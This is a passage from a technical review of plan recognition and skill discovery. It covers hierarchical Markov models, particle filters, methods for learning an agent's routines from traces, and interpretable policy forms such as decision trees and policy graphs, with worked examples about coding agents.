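The result depends on all three pieces of information. Suppose agents bound for the west exit usually enter a room from its east side. An agent's current square suggests where it came in, and therefore which exit it is bound for, unless the observer already knows where it came in. The starting time matters for a similar reason. An agent near its door has probably been walking for a while. If agents with different exits tend to select their doors at different times, the agent's position is evidence about its exit unless the observer knows when it set off.

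The theorem greatly reduces how much the observer has to store. With ten levels and four possible policies at each, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations, and without the theorem the observer would generally need a probability for each one. With the theorem, the *belief state* (the observer's probability distribution over everything hidden) becomes a chain in which each level connects directly only to its neighbours. Each link is a 4 × 4 table of probabilities, so the nine links take 144 numbers. Storage grows in proportion to the number of levels and to the square of the number of policies at each level.

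Updating the chain also takes little computation. After each step, the observer works upwards from the new state, revising the probabilities at each level according to whether its policy stopped, until it reaches a level whose policy continued. It replaces the policies that stopped, taking the probabilities of each replacement from the selection function of the policy above it, and leaves the links higher up unchanged. Bui and colleagues assume that the chance of a policy stopping falls exponentially with its level. Under this assumption, the average work per step doesn't depend on the number of levels.

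All this requires the observer to see the true states and to know when each policy stopped. In the eight-room building, the states show when a policy stopped, because every policy ends when the agent leaves the region it covers. *On the Recognition of Abstract Markov Policies* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2000) had already shown that recognition scales well with the number of levels for hierarchies of this kind. A coding agent's routines have no such regions to mark where they end. An agent that opens a file after running a failing test may have started on the patch or may still be working out how to reproduce the bug.

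The inferred probabilities depend on where the boundaries fall. Suppose the agent in the two-level example takes three steps north. If all three are in the same room, the probability that it is heading for the north exit is 0.79. Now suppose the second step takes it through the door into another room, where the two exit policies favour the north door as strongly as before. The third step is then evidence about a new choice of door, and it raises the probability to 0.85.

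### Sampling the states and the stops

Often the observer gets only noisy readings of the agent's position, or can't tell when its policies stop. The policies' starting states and times are then uncertain, so the theorem no longer applies and the size of an exact belief state again grows exponentially with the number of levels.

A *particle filter* approximates the belief state with many samples, which are guesses about what has happened, each weighted by how well it fits the observations. A plain particle filter for this model has to sample the agent's position, the stops and the policy at every level. A taller hierarchy adds more to sample at each step, so estimates from the same number of samples tend to get worse.

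Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2000), in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, describe a general way to reduce the guessing, which is to sample some of the variables and calculate the rest exactly. The gain comes from a standard way of splitting a variance. If $r$ stands for the sampled variables and $f$ for the quantity the observer wants to estimate, then

$$\text{Var}[f] = \text{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[f \mid r]\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}[f \mid r]\big]$$

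An exact calculation of everything except $r$ removes the second term.

In the two-level example, an observer can estimate the probability of the north exit after two steps north by guessing both the door and the exit many times. Each guess counts as 1 if the exit is north and 0 otherwise, and these values have a variance of 0.19. If the observer guesses only the door, it can use the exact probability of the north exit given that door, which is 0.82 for the north door and 0.11 for the others. The variance falls to 0.046, so the observer needs about a quarter as many guesses for the same precision.

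Bui and colleagues sample only the agent's position and the highest level that stopped, since knowing the history of both is what turns the belief state into a chain. Each sample consists of one guessed history, a weight, and the chain of policy probabilities that follows from that history. When a new observation arrives, the filter does the following for every sample:

1. It draws the agent's current position, using both the sample's chain and the new observation. Taking the observation into account at this point avoids wasting guesses on positions that the observation rules out.
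2. It works up the levels, drawing whether each policy has stopped, until it reaches one that hasn't. It has to draw a policy at each of these levels to do this, but it discards those draws afterwards.
3. It multiplies the sample's weight by the probability that the chain had given to the new observation.
4. It updates the chain exactly, treating the guessed position and stops as if they were true.
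5. It reads the probability of each policy from the updated chain.

The filter's estimate for any policy is the weighted average of these probabilities over all the samples. The filter also resamples, copying samples with high weights and dropping those with low weights. Bui and colleagues call this step crucial for controlling the error over time.

At each step a sample contains only two new guesses, however many levels the hierarchy has, so adding levels doesn't affect the accuracy. The computing time for a prediction is proportional to the number of samples times the number of levels.

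The technique is still in use. *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2025) applies it to noisy observations of a moving agent to infer where the agent is going. The paper reports fast and accurate results for "compliant" agents, which move the way the filter assumes.

### A simulated building and a real laboratory

Bui and colleagues first tested the filter on the eight-room building. They set the policies' probabilities by hand, simulated an agent's walk, and added noise that could place the agent in any neighbouring square. Both this filter and a plain particle filter then estimated which exit the agent was heading for. They ran each filter 50 times at each of several sample sizes and measured how much the estimates varied between runs.

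The standard deviation was about $0.26/\sqrt{N}$ for the plain filter and $0.055/\sqrt{N}$ for the Rao-Blackwellised one, where $N$ is the number of samples. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 676 samples with the plain filter and about 30 with the Rao-Blackwellised filter. Each Rao-Blackwellised sample takes longer to process, because it carries a chain that the filter has to update. Bui and colleagues therefore multiplied the variance by the computing time per update. The resulting *efficiency coefficient* (lower is better) was 0.0018 for the plain filter and 0.000235 for the Rao-Blackwellised one, an improvement of about eightfold.

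The coefficient measures how precisely a filter does its calculation, not how often the exit it rates most likely is correct. The filters also had the exact hierarchy and probabilities that generated the walk, which no observer of a real agent would have.

The second experiment tracked real people. Six fixed cameras covered a corridor, a computer vision laboratory and two offices, and supplied about two position readings per second. Bui and colleagues divided the floor into a grid and marked seven regions of interest, including the areas around a printer and two servers. They again built a hierarchy with three levels. The bottom level contained policies for what a person might do within a region, the middle level contained policies for moving around the laboratory or the corridor and offices, and the top level contained policies for leaving by the left or right end of the corridor. The system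 ran in real time on two 1 GHz computers. The efficiency coefficient was 0.06 for the plain filter and 0.011 for the Rao-Blackwellised one, a gain of about fivefold.

In one recording, a person walked up to a Linux server. The hierarchy had two policies for that region, using the server and passing through, and the system at first rated them as equally likely. As the person stayed in the same place, the system correctly rated "using the server" as more likely. It received only the person's positions, with no view of the screen or keyboard, but someone passing through rarely stands still, so each reading from the same spot made that policy less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a user stays put between readings with probability 0.9 and a passer-by with probability 0.5. Five readings from the same spot, or two and a half seconds, would then raise the probability of "using the server"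 from 50% to 95%.

The system also recognised that a second person was walking around the laboratory with no particular destination. At the top level, the probability that the first person would leave by the left end of the corridor rose as he walked that way, stayed flat while he was in the laboratory, and dipped when he came out and turned right into an office. It approached 1 once he left the office and headed left.

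These results show that the model can follow a real person at several levels at once, but they come from two people's paths. Bui and colleagues don't report how accurate the system was on a larger set of recordings. The server example also depends on which policies the hierarchy includes. It had no policy for stopping at the server to take a phone call, so a visitor who did that would have looked like a user too.

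### Sequences, memory and several plans at once

In the Abstract Hidden Markov Model, a policy selects the policy one level below it based only on the current state. Suppose someone in the laboratory intends to use the server, then collect a printout, then leave. If the state records only the person's position, the policy's choice can't depend on which of these steps the person has already done. Similarly, a coding agent's "fix the issue" policy can't depend on whether the agent has already run the tests unless the state description includes that fact. This restriction is serious for language-model agents, which read their own earlier messages before they act.

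A grammar is one way to represent sequences. Pynadath and Wellman (2000), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, describe a driver's plans with rules like those linguists use for sentences. One rule expands "drive" into "pass, then drive", and another expands "pass" into "move left, then move right". The probability of each rule depends on the state, so passing is unlikely if the driver prefers to go slower than the car in front or is close to the intended exit. The state includes things the observer can't see, such as the driver's preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. The observer can therefore infer these along with the plan.

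The grammar also allows for changes of mind. In the full version, a driver who wants to change lanes waits until it is safe and gives up if the car in front moves out of the way. However, a rule has to list its steps in a fixed order, and the driver can do only one thing at a time. The model also cannot use direct evidence about a plan, such as a driver in a convoy announcing a lane change by radio.

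Bui and colleagues' model is closely related to Pynadath and Wellman's. Bui and colleagues show that their hierarchy is equivalent to a grammar in which each rule either adds one lower-level policy and then returns to the current policy, or ends the current policy. With the addition of a "compound" policy, which runs a fixed list of policies in order, their model can represent everything that Pynadath and Wellman's grammars can.

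Researchers disagree somewhat about the computational complexity of inference with these grammars. For the full traffic grammar, which has 40 rules, Pynadath and Wellman calculate that a general-purpose method would need a belief state with more than 10²⁵ entries. Their own method stores a separate set of probabilities for each level, so its storage grows in proportion to the depth of the hierarchy, and it took one second per update on a workstation of the time. Bui and colleagues argue that the complexity of an exact method would most likely grow exponentially with the number of levels, even if the observer can see every state, because the times at which policies start and stop are still unknown. Their theorem supports this argument, because storing the levels separately is safe only if the levels above and below a policy are independent of each other, and that can fail when the observer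 doesn't know when the policy started. Pynadath and Wellman refer to proofs that their algorithm is correct, but they acknowledge that its computing time grows with the square of the number of combinations of hidden facts that fit the observations, and that each additional hidden fact multiplies that number.

Another solution is to give each policy an internal memory that it updates as it runs. *A General Model for Online Probabilistic Plan Recognition* (Bui, 2003) extends the Abstract Hidden Markov Model in this way. "Fix the issue" could then record that it has reached the testing stage, so this wouldn't have to be added to the description of the project. With memory, the model can represent a richer class of plans, and the Rao-Blackwellised filter still works.

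The original model also follows only a single top-level policy, so it can't represent a coding agent that switches back and forth between two bug reports before finishing either. The plan-execution model of Goldman et al. does allow interleaved plans, but Bui and colleagues note that it lacks an analysis of how much computation recognition would take. Saria and Mahadevan (2004), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition in Multiagent Systems*, extend the hierarchy to several cooperating agents. They analyse two rules for when a joint policy ends, either as soon as any agent finishes its part or only when all of them have.

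### The supplied hierarchy

Someone also has to supply the hierarchy, including all four parts of every policy. Bui and colleagues set the probabilities for the simulated building by hand, and suggest that future work could learn them from recorded runs.

Newer methods need fewer parameters. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, start from a list of the ways each task can be broken into subtasks, which need not have a fixed order. The probability of each breakdown falls exponentially with its cost, such as the number of subtasks, much as Ramírez and Geffner treat whole plans. At each point, the model assumes that the agent is equally likely to take any possible action that the plan's ordering allows next. It also allows for uncertainty about how much of the plan the agent has completed.

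Zhang and colleagues also extend their framework to actions that don't fit the hierarchy. Suppose an agent making soup picks up an onion, chops it and then picks up a plate, a step that isn't in any of the hierarchy's soup recipes. An earlier recogniser that used the same kind of hierarchy would have ruled out soup, whereas the newer one only lowers its probability. However, the newer recogniser outputs a probability for each overall goal, so unlike the Abstract Hidden Markov Model, it doesn't identify which subtask the agent is currently doing.

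*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) tracks the current routine, but with only one level of skills above single actions. A language model plans the moves of an agent playing cooperative cooking games with an unfamiliar partner, while a separate Bayesian calculation infers which skill from a fixed library the partner is using. The prior for each skill depends on how often the partner seems to have used it earlier in the game, and the partner's latest actions update it. The calculation assumes that the partner sticks to one skill over a short window of steps.

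The agent also uses this belief to decide when to replan. Before each update, it checks how probable the partner's recent actions were under the skill it had thought most likely. If those actions were very improbable and it had been confident in that skill, it replans. Goel and colleagues found that simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could earn similar rewards only by replanning more than 100 times per game.

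The agent doesn't know how its partner carries out each skill, so it uses the program that controls its own actions as a stand-in. This avoids the need for a separate set of action probabilities for every partner, but it also means the agent can mistake an unfamiliar way of doing one skill for a different skill.

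## How can the levels be learned when nobody supplies them?

An observer who has traces but no hierarchy must work out where one routine ends and the next begins, and what each routine does. Either problem would be fairly easy if the other were solved. The observer could learn a routine from a fully marked and labelled trace by counting how often each action follows each state. If the routines were known instead, the kind of inference that Bui and colleagues use could find the boundaries. Most methods therefore begin with a guess and improve the two answers together.

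### Six actions and two skills

Suppose an agent can move left (L) or right (R), and its trace is LLLRRR. The observer assumes that the agent has two skills. Skill A produces L with probability 0.9, skill B produces R with probability 0.9, and the agent switches skills with probability 0.1 between consecutive steps.

If skill A runs throughout, three of the actions are likely ones and three are slips, and none of the five gaps between steps contains a change. If A gives way to B after the third step, all six actions are likely ones, but one gap contains a change. The second explanation is 81 times as probable as the first:

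$$\frac{0.9^6 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1}{0.9^3 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^5} = \frac{9^3}{9} = 81$$

Each slip divides the probability of an explanation by nine, and so does each change, so one change is a more probable explanation than three slips. In the trace LLLRLL, explaining the single R without a slip would take two changes, to B and back again, so a slip is nine times as probable.

There are 64 ways to assign the two skills to the six steps of LLLRRR. If the agent is equally likely to start with either skill, the assignment AAABBB gets 76% of the probability. A change one step earlier or one step later gets 8.5% each. Adding up all 64 possibilities gives the probability that skill A was running at each step:

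| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | L | L | L | R | R | R |
| Probability of skill A | 97.7% | 97.8% | 89.3% | 10.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

So far the observer has known what the skills do. If the 0.9 and the 0.1 were only guesses, the observer could now improve them. The probabilities in the table add up to 3.00 steps of skill A, of which 2.85 were moves to the left, so the new estimate of the probability that A plays L is 0.95. The expected number of changes is 1.01 in five gaps, so the new probability of a change is 0.20. In a procedure called *expectation-maximisation*, the observer recalculates the table with these figures, re-estimates them, and repeats until they barely change. On this trace the 0.95 rises towards 1, which is far more confidence than six actions can justify.

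The procedure never separates the two skills if the observer starts by guessing that both play L with the same probability. Every step is then equally likely to belong to either skill, so the new estimates are also the same for both.

The answer also depends on what the observer counts as part of the state. Suppose the agent picked up a key after its third move. A single skill that plays L without the key and R with it, each with probability 0.9, explains all six actions without a change of skill. If the observer considered both explanations equally plausible beforehand, the single skill is now nine times as probable as the change from A to B.

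### Hidden skills and stopping events

In a realistic case, what a skill does and when it stops both depend on the state. Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, write out the probability of a trace for this case. Let $h_t$ be the skill running at step $t$, and let $b_t$ be 1 if the previous skill has just stopped and 0 if it has continued. The observer sees the states and actions but neither of these. Leaving out the environment's own probabilities, which don't depend on the policy, the trace and the hidden variables together have the probability

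$$P(\tau,h,b) \;\propto\; \eta(h_1 \mid s_1)\,\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(b_t,h_t \mid h_{t-1},s_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{h_t}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where

$$P(b_t,h_t \mid h_{t-1},s_t)=\begin{cases}\beta_{h_{t-1}}(s_t)\,\eta(h_t \mid s_t) & \text{if } b_t=1\\ 1-\beta_{h_{t-1}}(s_t) & \text{if } b_t=0 \text{ and } h_t=h_{t-1}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ is the probability that skill $h$ selects action $a$, $\beta_h(s)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s$, and $\eta(h \mid s)$ is the probability that the higher level selects $h$ next. The higher level may select the same skill again, so stopping doesn't always change the skill. In the six-step example, a change with probability 0.1 corresponds to a stop with probability 0.2, after which the agent picks one of the two skills at random.

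The likelihood of the trace is the sum of this expression over every possible sequence of skills and stops. With four skills and 100 steps, there are roughly 10⁷⁰ sequences. The *forward-backward algorithm* avoids listing them by making one pass from the start of the trace and one from the end, adding up probabilities as it goes. The computation grows only with the number of steps and the square of the number of skills. It gives the probability, at each step, that each skill was running and that each had just stopped.

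Expectation-maximisation would then choose the skills that best fit these probabilities. Fox and colleagues represent the skills as neural networks, and no formula gives the best fit for these, so their program slightly improves the networks and then recalculates the probabilities. They call this soft clustering because it divides each step among the skills and trains each skill on its share. They acknowledge that the underlying model closely resembles the Abstract Hidden Markov Model, but here the probabilities come from the traces.

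### More than one level of skills

Methods for learning several levels from unlabelled sequences predate their use on agents. In 1998, Fine, Singer and Tishby introduced the hierarchical hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state can contain a smaller model of the same kind that runs until it ends and then returns control. The observed data are a sequence of symbols, and the active state at every level is hidden. They fitted the model to English text, where different levels captured patterns of different lengths, and to cursive handwriting, where it identified strokes that recur across combinations of letters. The model has no term for the situation an agent is in, so it can't represent a skill that does different things in different situations.

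Fox and colleagues build their hierarchy from the bottom up. A skill's usefulness depends on the level above, and the level above can only use the skills that exist, so learning all the levels at once takes a great deal of data. They instead learn the lowest skills first, assuming that the higher level picks among them at random. Once those skills are learned, the program treats them as additional actions and looks for the next level. The random-choice assumption is false for any agent with a strategy, but the skills came out about as useful as those learned with a more realistic higher level. Fox and colleagues suspect that the more realistic model has more poor solutions where learning can get stuck.

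Fox and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated grid of 15 by 11 squares, divided into four rooms, in which an agent collects apples. They used 50 traces of 1,000 steps each and specified two levels with four skills in each. At the lower level, two skills moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms and two moved it from side to side. At the higher level, each skill took the agent to a particular room. A new learning agent that could use these skills as well as single moves earned about as much reward after 1,000 episodes as an agent limited to single moves did after 5,000.

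The second test used five Atari games. Fox and colleagues trained an agent on each game for a while, extracted skills from 100 of its runs, and then restarted the training with those skills available. The agents learned faster in four of the five games. In Atlantis, one skill seemed to wait for an incoming alien, fire the gun and stop when the alien was destroyed.

### How many skills are there?

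Fox and colleagues had to set the number of skills in advance, and they tuned it by checking how well the new learning agent performed. That is sensible for building a better agent, but an observer wants the number of skills the original agent had. A follow-up paper, *DDCO* (2017), instead uses cross-validation, comparing models with different numbers of skills on data not used to fit them.

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) sets a different number in advance, the maximum number of segments in a trace. The observed data are states and actions, as in Fox and colleagues' work, but the hidden variables are the segment boundaries and a code that summarises each segment. A neural network processes the trace and predicts where the first segment ends. It then assigns the segment a code, masks it out and moves on to the rest. A second network is trained to reproduce the actions in each segment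 from its code and the states. A prior favours segments close to a chosen length, because the model could otherwise cut the trace into single steps or leave it as one long segment.

Kipf and colleagues report that the model found the correct boundaries between tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world with many tasks and in a continuous control task. The model also handled longer sequences of tasks than those it was trained on. They note that giving the model the correct number of segments is itself a weak form of supervision.

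A preferred length is an odd way to decide when a routine ends. The coding agent's "reproduce the bug" ends when a script triggers the error, whether that takes five commands or fifty. In *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022) point out that *CompILE* sets the length of a segment when the skill starts, while the model of Fox and colleagues allows the skill to stop in any state, with a probability that depends on that state.

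Villecroze and colleagues keep the state-dependent stops and remove the need to choose the number of skills. Their prior allows infinitely many skills but gives most of them almost no probability. The first skill receives a random share of the total probability, the second a random share of what is left, and so on. In one setting the shares are on average a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so a new skill is worth adding only if it explains a good deal of behaviour. They report that this version performed as well as versions with a tuned number of skills, and that it outperformed both earlier methods in a variety of environments.

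Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning*, infer the number of policies from the data under harder conditions, because their observer sees only the states. The actions are hidden, as are the local policies, their number, and which policy applies in each state. To infer the actions, the observer must know how the environment responds to each one. Otherwise, the environment could have caused any movement, so the movement would reveal nothing about the agent.

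The usual prior for an unknown number of groups assigns a state to an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or to a new group with a small probability. If nine states form groups of six and three, a tenth might join them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and start its own group with probability 0.1. These probabilities don't depend on where the states are. Šošić and colleagues explain that the prior therefore works poorly when two local policies share some of their actions, since a single action then doesn't identify the policy that produced it. They prefer a prior that links each state to another, usually a nearby one, and treats each set of connected states as a group.

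Šošić and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent circling a point on a plane. The agent had eight local policies, each used in two separate regions. It could move in 24 directions and chose at random between the best one and the two next to it. From ten traces of 100 steps, the location-based method put most of its probability on the true number of policies. A mixture model that ignored location barely improved on an untrained model, even though it was given the true number. The errors were largest at the borders between regions.

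The location-based method suits an agent whose behaviour depends on where it is. It would suit a coding agent less well, because it assigns each local policy to a region of states rather than a stretch of time. An agent that opens the same file while reproducing a bug and again while patching it would appear to follow the same local policy both times, unless the state included which of the two it was doing.

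### Teams, and behaviour over whole episodes

The levels of a hierarchy can also be a team and its members. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) present MOHBA, the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer. It observes the states and every agent's actions, from recordings of complete episodes, and needs no access to rewards or to the agents' policies and internal states. The hidden variables are a joint code $z_\omega$ for the whole team's behaviour in an episode and an individual code $z_\alpha^i$ for each agent $i$. Training maximises

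$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log \pi^i(a_t^i \mid s_t, z_\alpha^i)\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D\big[q(z_\alpha^i \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z_\alpha^i \mid z_\omega)\big]\Big] + D\big[q(z_\omega \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z_\omega)\big]\Big)$$

The first term rewards individual codes from which the model can reproduce each agent's actions. $D$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, $q$ is the distribution of a code given the recorded episode, and $p$ is the distribution the model predicts. The middle term pulls each individual code towards the distribution predicted from the joint code, which ties the two levels together. The last term keeps the joint codes close to a set of clusters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of both penalties.

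One test used a simulated game in which two agents score when both are in region A, or when one is in A and the other in B, but not when both are in B. The data were 20,000 episodes from 50 training runs. Each agent had learned two behaviours, going to A and going to B, giving four possible combinations. Omidshafiei and colleagues found three dominant joint clusters, matching the three combinations that score. The two levels also helped to explain why the team's behaviour kept flipping between two clusters in one training run. The individual codes showed that one agent had settled on a region while the other kept switching between A and B.

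A larger simulation split the control of a running cheetah-like robot between two agents, one for the back leg and one for the front. Two of the gaits that the method separated had similar codes for the back leg but very different codes for the front leg, and video frames confirmed that the gaits differed in the front leg. The appendix to *Beyond Rewards* describes a four-legged robot controlled by four agents. In one cluster of episodes, one agent had learned a reasonable walk while the other three stood still. The team's middling score for those episodes would not have shown on its own that only one agent was walking.

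MOHBA gives each agent one code for the entire episode, so it can't find when an agent moves from one routine to the next. The hierarchy also wasn't essential for finding the clusters, since a simpler version with only a joint code grouped similar episodes about as tightly and found the same three clusters in the two-agent game. But this version was much worse at reproducing the agents' actions, with an error of 5.0 compared with 2.4, and it had no individual codes to compare with the joint one.

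### Traces without names

All of these methods assume that the observer knows which actions belong to which agent. Public stock-market data record orders and the state of the market, but not who placed each order, so the observer can't reconstruct any single trader's trace. In *K-SHAP*, Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023) try to group such anonymous state-action pairs by the strategy behind them.

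The method first trains one model on all traders together to predict the action from the state. For each order, it then uses a standard technique called SHAP to calculate how much each market feature contributed to the prediction. An order driven by a recent price rise gets a different set of contributions from one driven by a belief about the stock's real value, even if both are orders to buy. Finally, the method groups orders with similar contributions into a chosen number of clusters.

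Coletta and colleagues tested this in a simulated market, where they knew which strategy had produced each order. In the scores below, 1 means a perfect grouping and 0 means a grouping no better than chance.

| Strategies in the market | K-SHAP | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

K-SHAP is clearly better than its rivals, but with six strategies its grouping is closer to a random grouping than to the correct one. The results also depend on how the data is prepared. In a market with one rational and one irrational trading program, K-SHAP scored 0.00, but compressing the contributions to two dimensions before clustering raised the score to 0.42. The same step lowered the score for the three-strategy market from 0.50 to 0.23.

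Without the order of events, the state has to contain all the information. Coletta and colleagues demonstrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or betrays the other. When they gave the method no state, it couldn't separate a player who always cooperates from one who always betrays. When the state included the time step and the opponent's last move, the method separated them perfectly. They acknowledge that the method can't classify an action driven only by a sequence of earlier actions unless the state contains some trace of those actions. A language-model agent's next command often depends on such a sequence.

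*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) drops another assumption, that the observer knows which parts of the scene are agents. The observer sees a sequence of pictures of a 15-by-15 grid, with no labels for actions or agents. One moving object is an agent heading for an edge of the grid, and the other is a decoy that moves at random. The observer starts with the networks of another agent, which was trained to collect food, and adjusts them until they predict how the scene changes. Only a moving object that behaves like such an agent should be predictable this way. Goel and colleagues took a similar shortcut by letting an agent's own program stand in for its partner's.

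After 35 episodes, the system could play the edge game far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. Kuhn and colleagues infer from this that it had implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy. The evidence comes from five runs in one small world, with a single decoy and a starting agent built on the same design as the one observed. The researchers haven't yet tested the system on scenes with several real agents.

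### Are the learned levels the agent's own?

A method for finding skills will generally return some, whether or not the agent has any. In the four-room experiment, for example, Fox and colleagues generated the traces from an optimal policy computed with value iteration, a standard procedure that works out the best action for each state directly. That policy contained no skills or levels, yet the method produced a tidy hierarchy of moves between rooms. The hierarchy describes the building and the task well and helped a new agent learn, but it wasn't part of the mechanism that produced the behaviour.

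The best check is to generate behaviour from a known structure and see whether the method recovers it. Šošić and colleagues did this with their eight local policies, and Coletta and colleagues with their trading strategies, both in simulation. For real behaviour, researchers usually compare the result with human labels. Fox and colleagues applied their method to recordings of eight surgeons performing training exercises with a surgical robot, where experts had labelled the activity in every frame. Of the boundaries the method found, 72% had exactly one expert boundary within a window of 300 milliseconds, compared with 14% for random guesses. This is good evidence that the boundaries are meaningful to surgeons. However, the measure doesn't count expert boundaries that the method missed, so a method that marked only the most obvious ones could score highly.

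Omidshafiei and colleagues used recordings of 100 episodes of a simulated hide-and-seek game from each of four stages of training, which people had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They shuffled the episodes and hid the labels. Judging from plots, they report that the clusters corresponded well to the labels. But each label describes a stage of training, not what happened in each episode, so even a perfect match would show only that the method can distinguish the stages.

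Stability is easier to test because it requires no ground truth. The observer refits the model from different random starting points, called seeds, and checks whether the same skills reappear. *Beyond Rewards* reports such a test in its appendix, with three seeds for each of several settings. The main clusters reappeared throughout, but for the cheetah-like robot, increasing the number of dimensions in the codes from four to eight tended to produce more joint clusters. The number of behaviours therefore depended partly on a setting the analyst chose. A method can also be stable but wrong, since the one that found the four rooms would presumably find them again with any seed.

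Predicting unseen runs is a stronger test, as long as the model assigns the skills without looking at the actions it has to predict. Coletta and colleagues' results show why this condition matters. They had no ground truth for real orders in three NASDAQ stocks, so they measured how much the error in predicting actions fell when each cluster had its own model. K-SHAP reduced the error by 19–36%, and a rival method that fits the clusters and their policies together reduced it by 43–53%. But in the three-strategy simulation, the rival method scored only 0.13 at recovering the true strategies, compared with 0.50 for K-SHAP. The rival method sorts orders by how well each policy predicts their actions, so the actions in each cluster are bound to be easy to predict.

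Even a sound test on new runs can't show whether an agent has levels, because a single policy that takes the whole history into account could give every action the same probability as a hierarchy does. If the learned skills predict new runs well, that is a reason to use them for prediction and to prefer them to skills that predict worse.

None of these experiments used a language-model agent, whose actions are mostly free text. An observer would first have to map each command to one of a short list of actions, such as the vocabulary that Gao, Sun and colleagues use, and the choice of list would affect which skills a method could find. Researchers should still be able to plant a structure by having the harness give a coding agent a written procedure one stage at a time. They could then check whether a method recovers the stages from the commands alone.

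## Can a strategy be recovered as rules or code that people can read?

Most methods that learn skills from traces return neural networks or lists of numbers. An observer can use these to predict an agent's next action, but can't easily check them against a safety rule or explain them to a colleague. Researchers have therefore tried to recover strategies in forms that people can read, such as decision trees, graphs, logical formulas and programs.

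These forms keep different parts of a trace. In the invented example below, a coding agent fixes a bug in eight steps, and three yes-or-no features describe the state before each action.

| Step | Bug reproduced? | Untested edit? | Last test run passed? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Search |
| 2 | No | No | No | Write a script |
| 3 | No | No | No | Write a script |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Edit |
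| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Run the tests |
| 6 | Yes | No | No | Edit |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | Run the tests |
| 8 | Yes | No | Yes | Submit |

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a set of branching questions about the state, with an action at the end of each branch. One tree for this trace is:

- If the agent hasn't reproduced the bug, write a script.
- If it has, and there is an untested edit, run the tests.
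- If it has, and there is no untested edit, submit if the last test run passed and edit otherwise.

This tree gets seven of the eight actions right. It misses the search in step 1, because the features have the same values there as in steps 2 and 3, when the agent wrote scripts. No tree that uses only these features could do better. If the tree is pruned by removing its question about the last test run, it still gets six actions right. But the pruned tree never submits, so it would go on editing and testing forever.

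*Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020) uses decision trees to imitate two hand-coded policies. The method generates many candidate features from the state, grows a tree from the useful ones, and prunes it. The trees predicted both policies accurately and, when put in control, avoided failure for long periods even after heavy pruning. However, a plausible but wrong description of the state severely limited how well a tree could imitate the policy. Trees also generalised poorly if the training data didn't cover the full range of situations.

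A decision tree that makes one mistake can end up in a state the agent never reached, which its training data therefore doesn't cover. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the DAgger algorithm to add the states the tree reaches to the training data, along with the action the agent's policy would take in each. This requires access to the policy, so an observer who has only the traces can't do it.

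A tree can also describe more than actions. *TripleTree* (2020) groups states by a weighted mixture of the agent's action, the value it can expect, and how the state is changing. With all the weight on the action, the result is an ordinary policy tree.

### Policy graphs

A policy graph has a node for each described state and arrows for the actions that lead from one state to another. Gimenez-Abalos (2024), in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, explains that the probabilities come from counting. The observer counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each new state. The example trace gives this graph:

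| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bug not reproduced | Search (1/3) | Bug still not reproduced |
| Bug not reproduced | Write a script (2/3) | Bug reproduced (1/2) or not (1/2) |
| Bug reproduced, no untested edit | Edit | Untested edit |
| Untested edit | Run the tests | Tests pass (1/2) or fail (1/2) |
| Tests passed | Submit | End |

The graph includes the search that the tree omits, but doesn't show that the agent searched only once, at the start. Half of any new runs generated from the graph would reproduce the bug without any search, and others would include a search after a failed script.

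Because the graph records what each action leads to, it can also help to explain plans. In Gimenez-Abalos's example from the cooking game *Overcooked*, the system can describe an agent as intending to deliver soup, then list the moves that would deliver it and what each move changes. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) adds a "commitment threshold", which the user sets to balance how reliable such explanations are against how much of the behaviour they make interpretable.

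An observer can test a policy graph by letting it control an agent. If this agent performs worse than the original, the graph has probably lost something the original used. For example, Gimenez-Abalos reports that in work on agents that cooperate with a simulated human, the explanations became less reliable when the state description lacked information needed for cooperation. Equal performance is less informative, because agents can succeed equally often while working differently, as Badertdinov and Golubev found with coding agents. Gimenez-Abalos's argument that equal performance means the graph's explanations must capture the same processes is therefore too strong.

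### Temporal logic

A strategy can also span many steps, as when an agent keeps writing scripts until it reproduces the bug. Temporal logic can express this directly because it adds operators to ordinary logic, including X (at the next step), F (at some future step), G (at every step from now on) and U (until). The example becomes U(script, reproduced).

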